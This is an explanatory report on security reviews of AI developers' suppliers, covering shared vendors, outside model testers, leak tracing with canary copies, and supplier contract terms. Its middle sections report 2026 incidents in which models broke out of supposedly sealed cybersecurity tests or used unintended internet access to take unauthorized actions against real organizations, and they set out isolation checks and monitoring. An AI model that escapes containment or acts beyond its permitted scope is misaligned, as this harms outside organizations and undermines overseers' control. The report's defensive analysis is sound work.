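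Across the industry, sharing a vendor makes breaches rarer but larger. If four developers all use one vendor, there is a 2 percent chance each year that a breach affects all four. If each has its own vendor, the chance that at least one has a breach is 7.8 percent, but the chance that all four do is about one in six million. That last figure is far too low if the vendors share software such as LiteLLM, so a developer that splits its work among vendors for safety should also compare their component lists.

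Customers of a shared supplier have one advantage: they could jointly pay for a single deep audit instead of several shallow ones. If four developers would each have spent five days on Mercor, one examiner could spend 20 days there and trace its software much further back through the supply chain. The developers would all need to trust the examiner, because the work would reveal what each of them is training.

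A developer can also reduce what any vendor holds by having the work done on the developer's own platform, as many of Mercor's customers do. A breach at the vendor then exposes fewer guides and answers. But the vendor's workers need accounts in the developer's systems, and the developer has to review those accounts like any others. Project managers will also still discuss the work in the vendor's chat service, and Slack messages were among the first things Lapsus$ displayed.

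## Reviewing outside firms that test AI models

A developer can keep its most valuable material away from some suppliers, but a firm that tests an unreleased model has to be able to use it. Testers often need a version with reduced safeguards to learn what the model could do if nothing stopped it. In some tests the model has to attack a simulated company network, which is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's systems. A review of a testing firm therefore has to cover both theft from the developer and harm to outsiders.

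Testers have the same ordinary security problems as other suppliers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported two incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, someone probed its public-facing systems and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes no sensitive information was lost in either case. The account and key checks that work for other suppliers also suit faults like these.

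### Forms of access and their safeguards

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts testers' access into seven forms. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute, published the report after consulting 39 experts, including Omer Nevo of Irregular, a testing firm. Google funded the report.

Access also varies in depth. With "black-box" access, a tester can send the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings or the ability to train it further, and "white-box" access includes the weights. Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of each form of access as low, medium or high, but they list safeguards by risk, not by form of access. The table combines the ratings and the safeguards.

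| Form of access | What the tester may get | Risks rated high | Some of the safeguards proposed for those risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Answers, sometimes with the model's raw reasoning | Bypassing the model's safety training | A time-limited testing window, and agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Reading the model's internals | Weights and architecture | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Secure environments that block copying out, and session logs |
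| Changing the internals | Further training, or removal of safety controls | Tampering, safety bypass, harmful use, access that outlasts the project | Isolated training environments, vetting of testers, and credentials that expire automatically |
| Configuration | Standing instructions and settings | None | None needed for high risks, though several are medium |
| Training and evaluation data | Data samples and test results | Accidental exposure and, for training data, copying of the developer's methods | Tools that detect data leaving, and need-to-know approval |
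| Tools and connections | Ability to run code, network access, access tokens | Access that outlasts the project | Automatic expiry, and a checklist for ending access |
| Computing infrastructure | Details of servers and networks | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the project | Security keys, and an assessment of the tester's security before access begins |

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative, and developers can reasonably change them for a particular test. The researchers consider changing a model's internals the riskiest form of access overall. Yet their list of safeguards has no entry for tampering with a model, and the closest measure, isolated training, appears under safety bypass. They make developers responsible for the technical safeguards, and developers and testers jointly responsible for most of the others.

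One of their examples shows why a developer might prefer to let outsiders examine weights only on its own machines. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model without adequately restricting access to the files. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Ending a researcher's access doesn't remove copies that are already public.

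The report deals mainly with risks from malicious or careless people and largely leaves aside a model's own misbehavior. This matters most for tools and connections, the form of access that includes the internet. Hurel and colleagues rate only two risks for this access: hidden instructions in outside content, and access that outlasts the project. None of their safeguards checks that a test network is sealed. When RUSI published the report in May 2026, models in Irregular's test environment were already reaching real companies.

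### How one review found the fault

Irregular builds "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. For months, some of these environments had an internet connection that Irregular's customers didn't know about. The connection became known because one customer reacted to an incident elsewhere.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
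| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reaches real systems, the earliest case known so far |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic would report first |
| May | Google's Gemini reaches three companies' systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a different test environment and reached Hugging Face |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing old test runs and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
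| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and begins notifying the affected organizations |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its own case |
| August 5 | Meta confirms a case |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its cases |

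On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, in an incident that did not involve Irregular. Anthropic nevertheless checked whether its own models had reached the internet during tests that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. Six runs, in three incidents, had led to unauthorized access to real organizations, with four of them affecting the same one. All six had used Irregular's environment. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the access.

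That first review was incomplete because the AI agent used to search for the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs, which included the January incident, in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The total rose to seven runs in four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training for signs of internet access, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

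Irregular's other customers had similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had reached a real website from a test environment that Irregular had meant to isolate. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google's cases became public last. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Irregular told Google in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked. Google argued that disclosure wasn't warranted because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognized its mistake. Irregular confirms in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* that all these breaches were part of the same issue.

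Anthropic's review helped three competitors find a problem in their own tests, which is one benefit of sharing a supplier. But the public learned about the problem piecemeal over seven weeks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm waited for its customers to comment before it published its own account. In August, a US senator's office released a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

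### Two companies, one untested assumption

Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Irregular had built the network, and apparently neither company had checked that Anthropic's statement about it was true.

The companies describe the fault in slightly different ways. Anthropic refers to both a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration, while OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration. Irregular writes that the environments unintentionally allowed internet access, but also that such access is sometimes essential for a realistic test. It promises a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup with customers. The wording matters to an auditor because a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding need different repairs. If an engineer chose the wrong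 setting, the companies need a test of the network. If Irregular and its customer had different ideas of the right setting, they also need a written agreement, because each could have checked the network and been satisfied. Neither seems to have published the specification they were working from.

Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real internet domain, and some models mistook the real site for their target. However, Anthropic describes three different scenarios in its first three incidents, and the matching name explains only one of them. All three had the open connection, so changing the company name would not have made the other two safer.

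Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company, but it missed this little-known domain. It now recommends repeating the check before each run, since people register new domains all the time. Testers could also use addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, though a model might recognize such an address as part of a test and behave differently.

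Anthropic was already working to improve its security when these tests took place. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide program that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company concedes that the program missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

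Sampling transcripts was unlikely to find this fault, because it affected only six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 4 percent chance of including at least one affected run, and a sample of 10,000 a 36 percent chance. Testing the network would have been far more effective, because the connection was open whether or not a model used it.

### How to check that a test is isolated

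Before any model runs, the developer and tester should agree on a short document that lists every outside connection the environment is supposed to have. For a sealed test, this is usually just the connection to the model. The document should also name one person who sets up the isolation, another who tests it, and anyone who may change the isolation or stop a run. At Irregular, a line reading "internet access: none" would have given both companies something specific to confirm.

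Anthropic now also asks testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. It asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no internet access may be false. An instruction still applies if the network is open by mistake, though a model may not obey it.

The person responsible should test the isolation before each series of runs. One way is to start a small program inside the environment that tries to contact an internet server the developer controls. If anything arrives at the server, the runs can't begin. The program should run on every machine in the environment and try several kinds of connection, because a firewall that blocks web pages may let other traffic through. The examiner should first run it with a connection deliberately open to confirm that it can reach the server, since a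 broken program would also send nothing.

All this can take minutes once somebody has written the program. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, which involves thousands of simulations and settings that vary between experiments. People skip slow manual checks under this kind of time pressure, and last week's result may no longer be valid if the settings have changed since.

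A passed check doesn't show that a model can't break out, as OpenAI's models did in July. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. It also wants testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model that can't reach its intended target is more likely to look for another one.

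**Both companies should be able to read the logs.** The developer may have a transcript of what the model wrote and did, while the tester has the network traffic records. Either can reveal a problem, but Irregular says transcripts are hard to monitor automatically. Ordinary security tools raise alarms constantly because the model is supposed to be attacking something. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

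Network logs make this easier in a sealed test. Any successful connection to an address outside the agreed list is a fault, so nobody has to judge whether an attack was legitimate. An automatic rule can stop the run and alert someone at each company. The affected Anthropic runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was probably time to intervene in at least some of them. An examiner can test this alarm the same way as one for stolen keys, in this case with one harmless outside connection during a practice run.

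After a similar incident elsewhere, a developer should review the tester's past runs. It should first compare the tester's own count of those runs with the number of transcripts available for review. This comparison might have exposed the set that Anthropic's first search missed. A simple search for outside addresses can then narrow down the transcripts to read. In Anthropic's second review, such a search left about 2 percent of them.

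The review should also include the developer's own tests. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the review begun in July found more cases in Anthropic's evaluations, some of which had used live websites. Anthropic has since dropped some of those evaluations and moved others offline. METR has done an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that an agent hacked a third party.

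### How strict should the conditions be?

Testers have good reasons to want more access. Hurel and colleagues cite research arguing that black-box testers can misidentify why a model behaves as it does because they know so little about its design. They also cite a 2025 British government paper that found that firms assessing AI systems struggle to get the information they need. Developers that sign a European code of practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to model versions without safeguards where appropriate. But "sufficient" has no agreed definition, so a developer that wants to avoid an unfavorable result can cite security as a reason to limit a test.

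Irregular makes a similar argument for internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with the model. The developer might then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had accepted this argument and deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, models from Anthropic or OpenAI took unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. AISI has found no resulting harm. Checking for an open connection would not have helped, because the access was intentional. The models had no specific instructions on how they could use it, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the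 activity began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as they improved. Staff must now justify each grant of internet access, and AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. The models needed the internet to download tools, so a tester could often provide a fixed set of tools inside a sealed network instead. This wouldn't work for a test of how well a model finds new information online.

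Developers worry that others, including states, will steal their methods and weights or tamper with their models. Since the summer they also have to worry that a model might harm people outside the test while a tester is using it. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them only once its new practices were in place. Under these practices, tests run in sealed environments by default. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its permitted scope.

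These conditions could be expensive for a small tester, especially the lengthy attempts to escape and the continuous monitoring. If only a few firms can afford them, more developers will depend on the same few test environments, and one wrong setting could again affect several developers at once. Developers could reduce the cost by sharing their isolation programs and monitoring tools with testers.

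I think developers should be strict about isolation and more generous about access to the model. Most tests work just as well on a sealed network, but withholding a model's internals or the version without safeguards can prevent a tester from finding a serious problem. Monitoring creates a harder conflict, because a developer that reads every transcript as it is produced also sees the tester's unpublished exercises and could train its next model to pass them. The two companies can avoid some of this by sharing network logs from the start and agreeing in advance when the developer may see full transcripts. Irregular also wants the rules for sharing transcripts settled beforehand, since companies that wait until after an incident have to negotiate them while trying to find out who was harmed.

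## Working back from a leak to its source

A developer often learns of a leak when the leaked material turns up in public, such as a page of a confidential grading guide on a workers' forum. Investigators then have to work out which copy the page came from, who held that copy and how the page got out. Suppose the page comes from one of the 12 guides that the developer in the earlier example shares with its labeling firm.

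### From a leaked page to a list of people

The investigators first make sure that neither company deletes anything. Many systems erase logs after 30 or 90 days, and staff trying to help can destroy evidence sooner by wiping an infected laptop. Staff should revoke stolen keys immediately but keep an untouched copy of the machine that held them.

How useful a supplier's logs are depends on what it agreed to keep. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires certain subcontractors to preserve evidence after an incident, keep security logs for at least a year and hand over relevant logs on request. The subcontractors must also be able to trace each privileged action to a named person or an approved service account, which rules out shared logins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further at the fourth of their five security levels, where a developer writes its most important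 logs to media that nobody can overwrite, so an intruder with an administrator's password can't edit them.

Next, the investigators identify which version leaked. Suppose the page includes a paragraph that the developer added on March 3 and a typo that it corrected on March 17. The copy comes from a version that was current during those two weeks. This doesn't date the leak, since a grader could have saved the file in March and posted it in August. If a whole file leaked, the investigators can compare its hash with those of the stored versions to see whether it is identical to one of them.

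The investigators then list everyone who had access to that version. Suppose the access log shows that 31 people at the labeling firm and 14 at the developer opened the guide in those two weeks. The investigators also need to include people who received it as an email attachment, administrators, and any sub-supplier that stores the firm's files or backups. Investigators who work for the developer may be tempted to leave out its own 14 people. If the guide also had a public link, nobody can complete the list.

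To build a timeline, the investigators combine both companies' records and convert every entry to one time zone. For example, 6 p.m. on November 8 in San Francisco is 2 a.m. on November 9 in UTC, the standard reference time. Clocks can also be wrong by several minutes, which can make a download appear to come before the login that allowed it. The investigators can correct this by finding an event that both companies logged, such as a file transfer, and comparing the two recorded times.

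The timeline will usually fit more than one explanation, so the investigators write down what each would predict.

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A grader copied the page | The grader's account opened that version | The leak includes guides the grader could not open |
| An intruder used the grader's account | A login from an unfamiliar device or network | Every login came from the grader's usual device |
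| Someone at the developer leaked it | A developer's account opened that version | The page has a mark found only in the labeling firm's copy |
| A stranger found a public link | The link was open after March 3 | The sharing history shows no open link |

The most useful records are those that would differ depending on which explanation is true. A log entry showing that a grader's account opened the guide fits either of the first two explanations, but the network address of the login may help decide between them. None of these tests is conclusive. For instance, an intruder who controls the grader's laptop will seem to be the grader.

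When logs are missing, investigators should state how large the gap is. Suppose someone could have copied the guide on any of 90 days, all equally likely, but the logs cover only 60. Even if a search of the logs caught every theft on those 60 days, it would miss one theft in three, so "We found no evidence of access" would be true but not very reassuring.

Company statements about leaks often mix strong claims about what was confirmed with weaker claims that no evidence was found. In May 2026, a malicious version of an outside software package infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company "confirmed" that only a limited set of credentials left the affected code repositories, but "found no evidence" that anyone had accessed user data. A customer can ask which logs support each claim and what period they cover.

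### Canary copies

In the example, the investigators have 45 names and may be unable to narrow the list further. A developer can prepare for this by giving each recipient a canary copy, which has small, unique changes that identify the recipient if it leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list two versions of this at level 4. "Data access fingerprinting" gives copies of critical data a marker unique to each user or team. "Canary traps" alter the sensitive material itself, such as a setting in a training recipe, and the developer watches for the altered versions elsewhere. Most level 4 measures, such as shielded rooms and approval for foreign travel, are expensive or disruptive. Canary copies need little more than a short program and a list of recipients, so a developer can use them without adopting the rest of the level.

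Suppose the developer wants to send each of 40 suppliers a slightly different copy of a guide. It picks six places where either of two versions would do, such as "begin" or "start", "10" or "ten", and the order of two examples. Six independent choices give 2^6 = 64 distinct copies, while five would give only 32. If the developer writes 0 for the first version and 1 for the second, each copy has a six-digit code. A leaked guide with the code 010110 came from the copy sent to the supplier with that code.

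Giving each of the labeling firm's 104 workers a different copy would take seven changes (128 possible copies), and 12,000 workers would need 14 (16,384 possible copies). The developer has to keep the list of codes secret, because anyone who has it could imitate another recipient's copy. A code identifies the leaked copy but not the leaker, who may be the recipient or someone who stole the copy from them.

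If the leaked page contains only three of the six places, the visible part of the code matches eight of the 64 possible copies. With 40 suppliers, about five would still be suspects.

A language model can reword a guide in seconds, removing the small differences in wording that distinguish one recipient's copy from another's. Changes of substance, such as an invented name in an example or the order of two steps, are more likely to survive. But these changes have to be harmless, because honest recipients will follow the altered guide. A mark also won't help if a rival uses the stolen method without publishing it.

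Rewording can also change a mark into its alternative, for example if someone retypes "ten" as "10". With 40 of the 64 codes in use, one wrong digit has a 62 percent chance (39/63) of producing another supplier's code. The developer would then accuse an innocent firm on seemingly perfect evidence.

Two suppliers who collude can compare their copies and see where they differ. If their codes are 010110 and 011010, they will notice the third and fourth places. They can mix the two versions and publish a copy with the code 010010, which may be a third supplier's. They can't detect the code in the four places where their copies agree.

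More marks help with all of these problems, but how the developer uses them also matters. The table covers a hypothetical case with 40 suppliers and a leak in which a random half of the marks survive.

| Marks in the guide | Chance that the leak fits only one supplier |
|---|---|
| 6 different changes | Less than 0.1% |
| 18 marks: the same 6 changes, each made in three places | 64% |
| 18 different changes, with a random code for each supplier | 93% |

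Repeating a change helps only if its other copies are lost, while each additional independent change roughly halves the number of innocent suppliers who still fit the leak. Random 18-digit binary codes also differ in nine places on average, so the true supplier's code will almost always be the closest match even if one digit is wrong.

Colluders are harder to catch. Suppose two of them combine their copies before leaking, choosing at random wherever the copies differ. With 18 marks, the leaked copy would match each colluder's code in 13 or 14 places on average and an innocent supplier's in nine. But there is a 45 percent chance that at least one of the 38 innocent suppliers would match in 14 or more. With 100 marks, the averages would be 75 and 50, and the chance that any innocent supplier matched in 70 or more would be about 0.15 percent. A short guide doesn't have room for 100 unnoticeable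 changes, though a large dataset might.

### The Mistral leak

In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked the weights of a model made by Mistral, a French AI company. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face around January 28, under the name "miqu-1-70b". An anonymous user linked to them on the forum 4chan the same day. The model did very well on some tests, and its instructions used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. People guessed that Mistral had released it secretly, or that an employee or customer had leaked it.

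Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described the files as a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Quantizing a model means rounding its numbers so that it runs on cheaper computers. Mistral had trained the old model from Meta's Llama 2 so it could start work quickly with a few selected customers.

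The public evidence for this route is mainly Mensch's own statement, which named neither the customer nor the employee, but his account fits the prompt format and the quantized files. Identifying the version would have helped Mistral considerably in finding the source, because only a few customers should have had that model.

Mensch mentioned a watermark but did not say how Mistral found the source. If every customer's copy had the same mark, it could show only that the model was Mistral's. To identify the customer from the watermark, Mistral would have needed a different mark in each copy. It could also have found the employee another way, such as by asking its customers.

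In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion attached to the files on Hugging Face, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantizing the model. Another replied that Mistral itself had shared a quantized version with partners, though someone might have quantized the smaller files again. Mistral does not seem to have answered. Quantizing rounds the weights, which can erase a watermark made of tiny changes to them. A watermark is more likely to survive if it is an odd response that the model was trained to give to a secret question.

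Mistral finished the main training of this model in September 2023, on the day it released Mistral 7B. Customers could therefore have held copies for up to four months before the leak. By then, a customer that kept logs for 90 days would have lost those from the first month.

An access review at the customer might have found nothing wrong, since the employee may well have needed the file for work. As with Meta's LLaMA, keeping the weights on the developer's own servers would have prevented the leak. Users soon converted and reposted the files. Mensch didn't demand their removal, but suggested on the page that the poster "might consider attribution".

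### Sixteen days at Mixpanel

The Mixpanel breach of November 2025 shows how long it can take a customer to learn what a supplier has lost. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected a text-message phishing campaign on November 8. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware on November 9 of an attacker who had exported a dataset. The two dates may refer to different events, or to the same evening in different time zones. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and shared the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI doesn't say when Mixpanel first notified it, so it may have waited as long as 16 days for the data, or much less.

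Published accounts also disagree about who announced the breach first. TechCrunch's *A data breach at analytics giant Mixpanel* puts OpenAI's post two days after Mixpanel's, while The Record's *Millions impacted by PornHub, SoundCloud data breaches* puts it one day before. OpenAI's post is dated November 26. Investigators find similar conflicts in private records and should prefer the original entry to a later summary.

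Besides names, email addresses and approximate locations, the dataset included users' operating systems, the websites that had referred them, and identification numbers for users and organizations. OpenAI said it contained no chats, credentials or government identity documents. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it also had no advertising identifiers from phones, which would have made it easier to link people to their activity in other apps. OpenAI first described the victims as users of its developer platform. On December 19 it clarified that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to that platform. It said it had already notified these people along with everyone else affected.

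OpenAI could have done part of this reconstruction without Mixpanel. TechCrunch examined the network traffic of several apps that use Mixpanel's code and saw that they sent data such as the type of device and each tap or login. A developer can check its own website the same way in an afternoon or, better, keep a current list of what it sends to each analytics firm. It would then know immediately the most a thief could have taken, but would still need the supplier to identify which users' records the thief had copied.

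OpenAI published its account one day after it received the dataset. A security adviser quoted by ITPro praised the company for alerting users and cutting ties quickly, which is fair for the steps OpenAI controlled.

A dispute over another Mixpanel customer's data shows why investigators should test rival explanations for a leak even when they know which vendor stored the data. In December 2025, the website Pornhub announced that hackers had taken some users' data through the Mixpanel breach. Mixpanel told Cyber Daily that it could find no sign that anyone had stolen the data from Mixpanel in November or at any other time. It said that a legitimate employee account at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed the data in 2023. Pornhub later worded its notice more cautiously, referring to an incident "involving data from" an analytics provider.

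ShinyHunters, the group that was extorting Mixpanel's customers, claimed to have 94 gigabytes of data with more than 200 million records, according to Security Affairs' *Pornhub targeted in extortion attempt following Mixpanel breach exposing user activity*. The size doesn't show where the data came from, so an investigator would compare the fields, record order and latest date in the stolen files with those in the 2023 download. A record created after that download would rule it out as the only source. Mixpanel says it reviewed login, session and export logs "across impacted accounts". If it looked only at accounts it already believed the attacker had reached, it could have missed another compromised account.

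OpenAI does not appear to have published any results of the supplier reviews it announced after the breach, such as how many suppliers it examined, what it found or whether it dropped any others. It had also promised stricter requirements. Its security measures for subcontractors, updated in June 2026, contain detailed rules but no review findings. They cover professional services, so they may not apply to an analytics firm like Mixpanel, which they don't mention.

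### Route, cause and blame

An investigation can establish how data leaked without explaining what made the leak possible. The attack on Mixpanel began with a fraudulent text message and ended with the export of a dataset, but it is less clear why the attack succeeded. TechCrunch asked Mixpanel's chief executive whether employees' accounts required a second login step, among more than a dozen other questions, and got no answer. OpenAI's choices also contributed to the damage. Each customer of an analytics firm decides what data to collect, and a dataset without names and email addresses would have been much less useful for phishing.

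OpenAI was more open about the cause of its TanStack incident. The attack came through the malicious package, and OpenAI had been introducing settings that would have blocked the download, but the two infected devices did not have them yet. A supplier that reports only how an attacker got in may fix only that entry point, so a customer should also ask which control was missing or failed, and whether the same fault exists elsewhere.

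Blame for a leak can't be determined from logs alone, because it depends on what each party had promised and could reasonably have done. A California resident sued OpenAI and Mixpanel on December 1, 2025, accusing both of failing to protect users' data. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, OpenAI asked the court to send the dispute to individual arbitration under its terms of use. Mixpanel asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the plaintiffs were OpenAI's customers, not Mixpanel's. The plaintiffs dropped the case before responding to either request, so the court never decided whether either company was at fault. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, which leaves them free to sue again.

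## Contract terms and laws behind supplier reviews

A developer can test its own keys and storage freely, but it needs a supplier's consent to inspect the supplier's offices, staff and systems. That consent is easiest to get before the developer signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. The contract also determines how soon the supplier must report a breach and whether the developer may see the logs afterward.

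### Eight terms and their wording

The table shows how a contract with the labeling firm in the earlier examples might word each term. All the wording is invented.

| Term | Wording that is hard to enforce | Wording that an auditor can use |
|---|---|---|
| Right to audit | The firm will cooperate with reasonable requests | The developer or its auditor may inspect the listed systems and sites once a year, and at any time after an incident |
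| Minimum controls | The firm will maintain industry-standard security | Every account needs a second login step, and a leaver's accounts close within one business day |
| Incident notice | The firm will promptly report confirmed breaches | The firm reports a suspected breach within 24 hours and lists the affected files within five days |
| Sub-suppliers | The firm will choose subcontractors with care | No sub-supplier receives the guides until the developer approves it and it signs the same terms |
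| Repair deadlines | The firm will fix faults as soon as practicable | The firm revokes exposed keys within an hour and fixes critical faults within 15 days |
| Retesting | None | The developer may repeat any failed test after the repair |
| Return or deletion | The firm will delete data when the contract ends | The firm deletes the guides from laptops, chat services and backups within 30 days, and the developer may watch a search for them |
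| Termination | Either side may terminate for material breach | The developer may cut off access at once, and may leave without penalty if the firm misses a repair deadline |

Keys need their own deadline because 15 days is far too long. In the two thefts that Wiz traced, someone first used each stolen key after 30 minutes.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft require

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish security requirements for their suppliers, but Anthropic does not appear to. The table compares OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), the stricter rules that OpenAI set in June 2026 for subcontractors in professional services, and Google's *Information Protection Addendum* (2024).

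| Subject | OpenAI, suppliers in general | OpenAI, professional services | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Within 48 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Repair of serious flaws | 60 days, or an explanation of the remaining risk | 15 days if critical, 30 if high, 90 if moderate | 90 days if material |
| Inspection by the customer | On reasonable notice, until a year after the contract ends | The same, during business hours | Once a year, to an agreed plan |
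| Sub-suppliers | Equally strict contracts, and names on request | OpenAI's written approval first | Google's written approval first, a yearly review and a public list |
| Penetration tests | Yearly for online services, by an outside firm | By an outside firm, with no set interval | Yearly by an outside firm, and Google may run its own |

The event that starts a notice period matters more than the number of hours allowed. OpenAI's general terms cover any "actual or suspected" incident, while Google's definition requires a reasonable degree of certainty that someone misused or reached its information. Fireworks AI found someone misusing its credentials on October 6, 2026, and told Uber on October 9. Their contract is not public, but a 24-hour limit that began with suspicion on October 6 would have required a warning by October 7, the day the intruder read Uber's data. If the 24 hours had begun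 only when Fireworks was reasonably certain that someone had reached Uber's data, the October 9 notice might have been on time.

OpenAI's *Supplier Data Processing Addendum* (2023) requires a supplier to identify everyone whose personal data a breach may have affected, but sets no deadline for doing so, so a breach notice can arrive on time and contain very little. OpenAI received the affected dataset from Mixpanel 16 days after Mixpanel became aware of its attacker, though it isn't public whether the addendum applied to Mixpanel. After a breach, the addendum also requires a supplier to audit itself and give OpenAI a written report with a repair plan, and it lets OpenAI send its own auditor without the usual ten business days' notice.

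Google's yearly audit right covers only the protection of personal information at the places where suppliers handle it. A grading guide usually contains no personal information, so to check how a vendor protects one, Google would have to rely on a more general clause that gives it "reasonable access" to staff, documents and infrastructure. Google may accept a SOC 2 report or ISO certificate from the past 12 months in place of the audit if an officer of the supplier certifies that the controls haven't materially changed. An auditor doesn't test that statement, so it has the same weakness as a bridge letter.

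Google has extra rules for outsourcing firms where at least 15 people work on Google's systems from the firm's own premises. These workers must use closed rooms without phones, bags or paper, which would stop a grader from photographing a guide. Graders who work from home can't follow such a rule. If one of these firms has more than one security incident within 90 days, Google can make it pay for an assessment by a security company that Google approves. Google can then require a second assessment within a year to confirm that the firm fixed the serious findings. The two intrusions at Fireworks came 18 days apart, so a clause like this would have given Fireworks' customers the right to an outside assessment and a retest.

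OpenAI's rules for professional services bar a subcontractor's staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing. Subcontractors must also report gaps in their compliance and get OpenAI's approval for the plan to fix them. But unless the contract sets other terms, they must keep OpenAI's confidential data for seven years, while OpenAI's right to inspect them ends one year after the contract does. A subcontractor could therefore hold the data for years after OpenAI loses the right to inspect. A developer can avoid this by making the inspection right last as long as the supplier has the data.

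OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel in November 2025 after a breach, and promised stricter requirements for suppliers. Its general security measures still date from five months before the breach. OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), updated in October, is newer and applies to all suppliers. It gives them 48 hours to report compromised models, serious vulnerabilities and unauthorized sub-suppliers, and requires them to get approval for any AI tool that processes OpenAI's data. Suppliers also may not discourage anyone from reporting concerns directly to OpenAI. This last rule could help an auditor more than another certificate would, because a supplier's graders know whether their team shares a login and can report it.

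Google and OpenAI both restrict what a supplier may say about an incident. Google requires permission for public statements that refer to it, and OpenAI controls the notices sent to affected people. Such restrictions could slow warnings to a supplier's other customers. OpenAI's data addendum sensibly allows a supplier to tell another customer about that customer's own data, as long as the supplier does not identify OpenAI.

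Microsoft enforces its supplier rules through its purchasing system. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires suppliers in the program to declare every year whether they comply, and gives them 90 days to respond. If a supplier misses the deadline, its status turns "Red", and Microsoft's staff can't place new orders covered by the program until the status is "Green" again. This block is automatic, whereas contracts usually leave someone to decide whether a late answer is worth a dispute.

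Microsoft's suppliers choose which kinds of data they want approval to handle, and the riskier choices require independent proof. A supplier that keeps highly confidential product information on its own systems needs an outside assessment or an ISO 27001 certificate. If it works entirely inside Microsoft's network, its own declaration is enough, even for highly confidential data. That is reasonable for storage, since Microsoft controls the machines, but it provides no independent check of the supplier's staff.

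The supplier selects and pays the assessor. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) lists 63 requirements and instructs assessors to validate the supplier's declaration. The supplier must fix every failure before submitting the letter, which may not report any unmet requirement. Assessors must use a remarks column to record any problems they found, so Microsoft can see what the supplier had to fix. Microsoft can also ask an assessor for the testing records.

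### Customers without bargaining power

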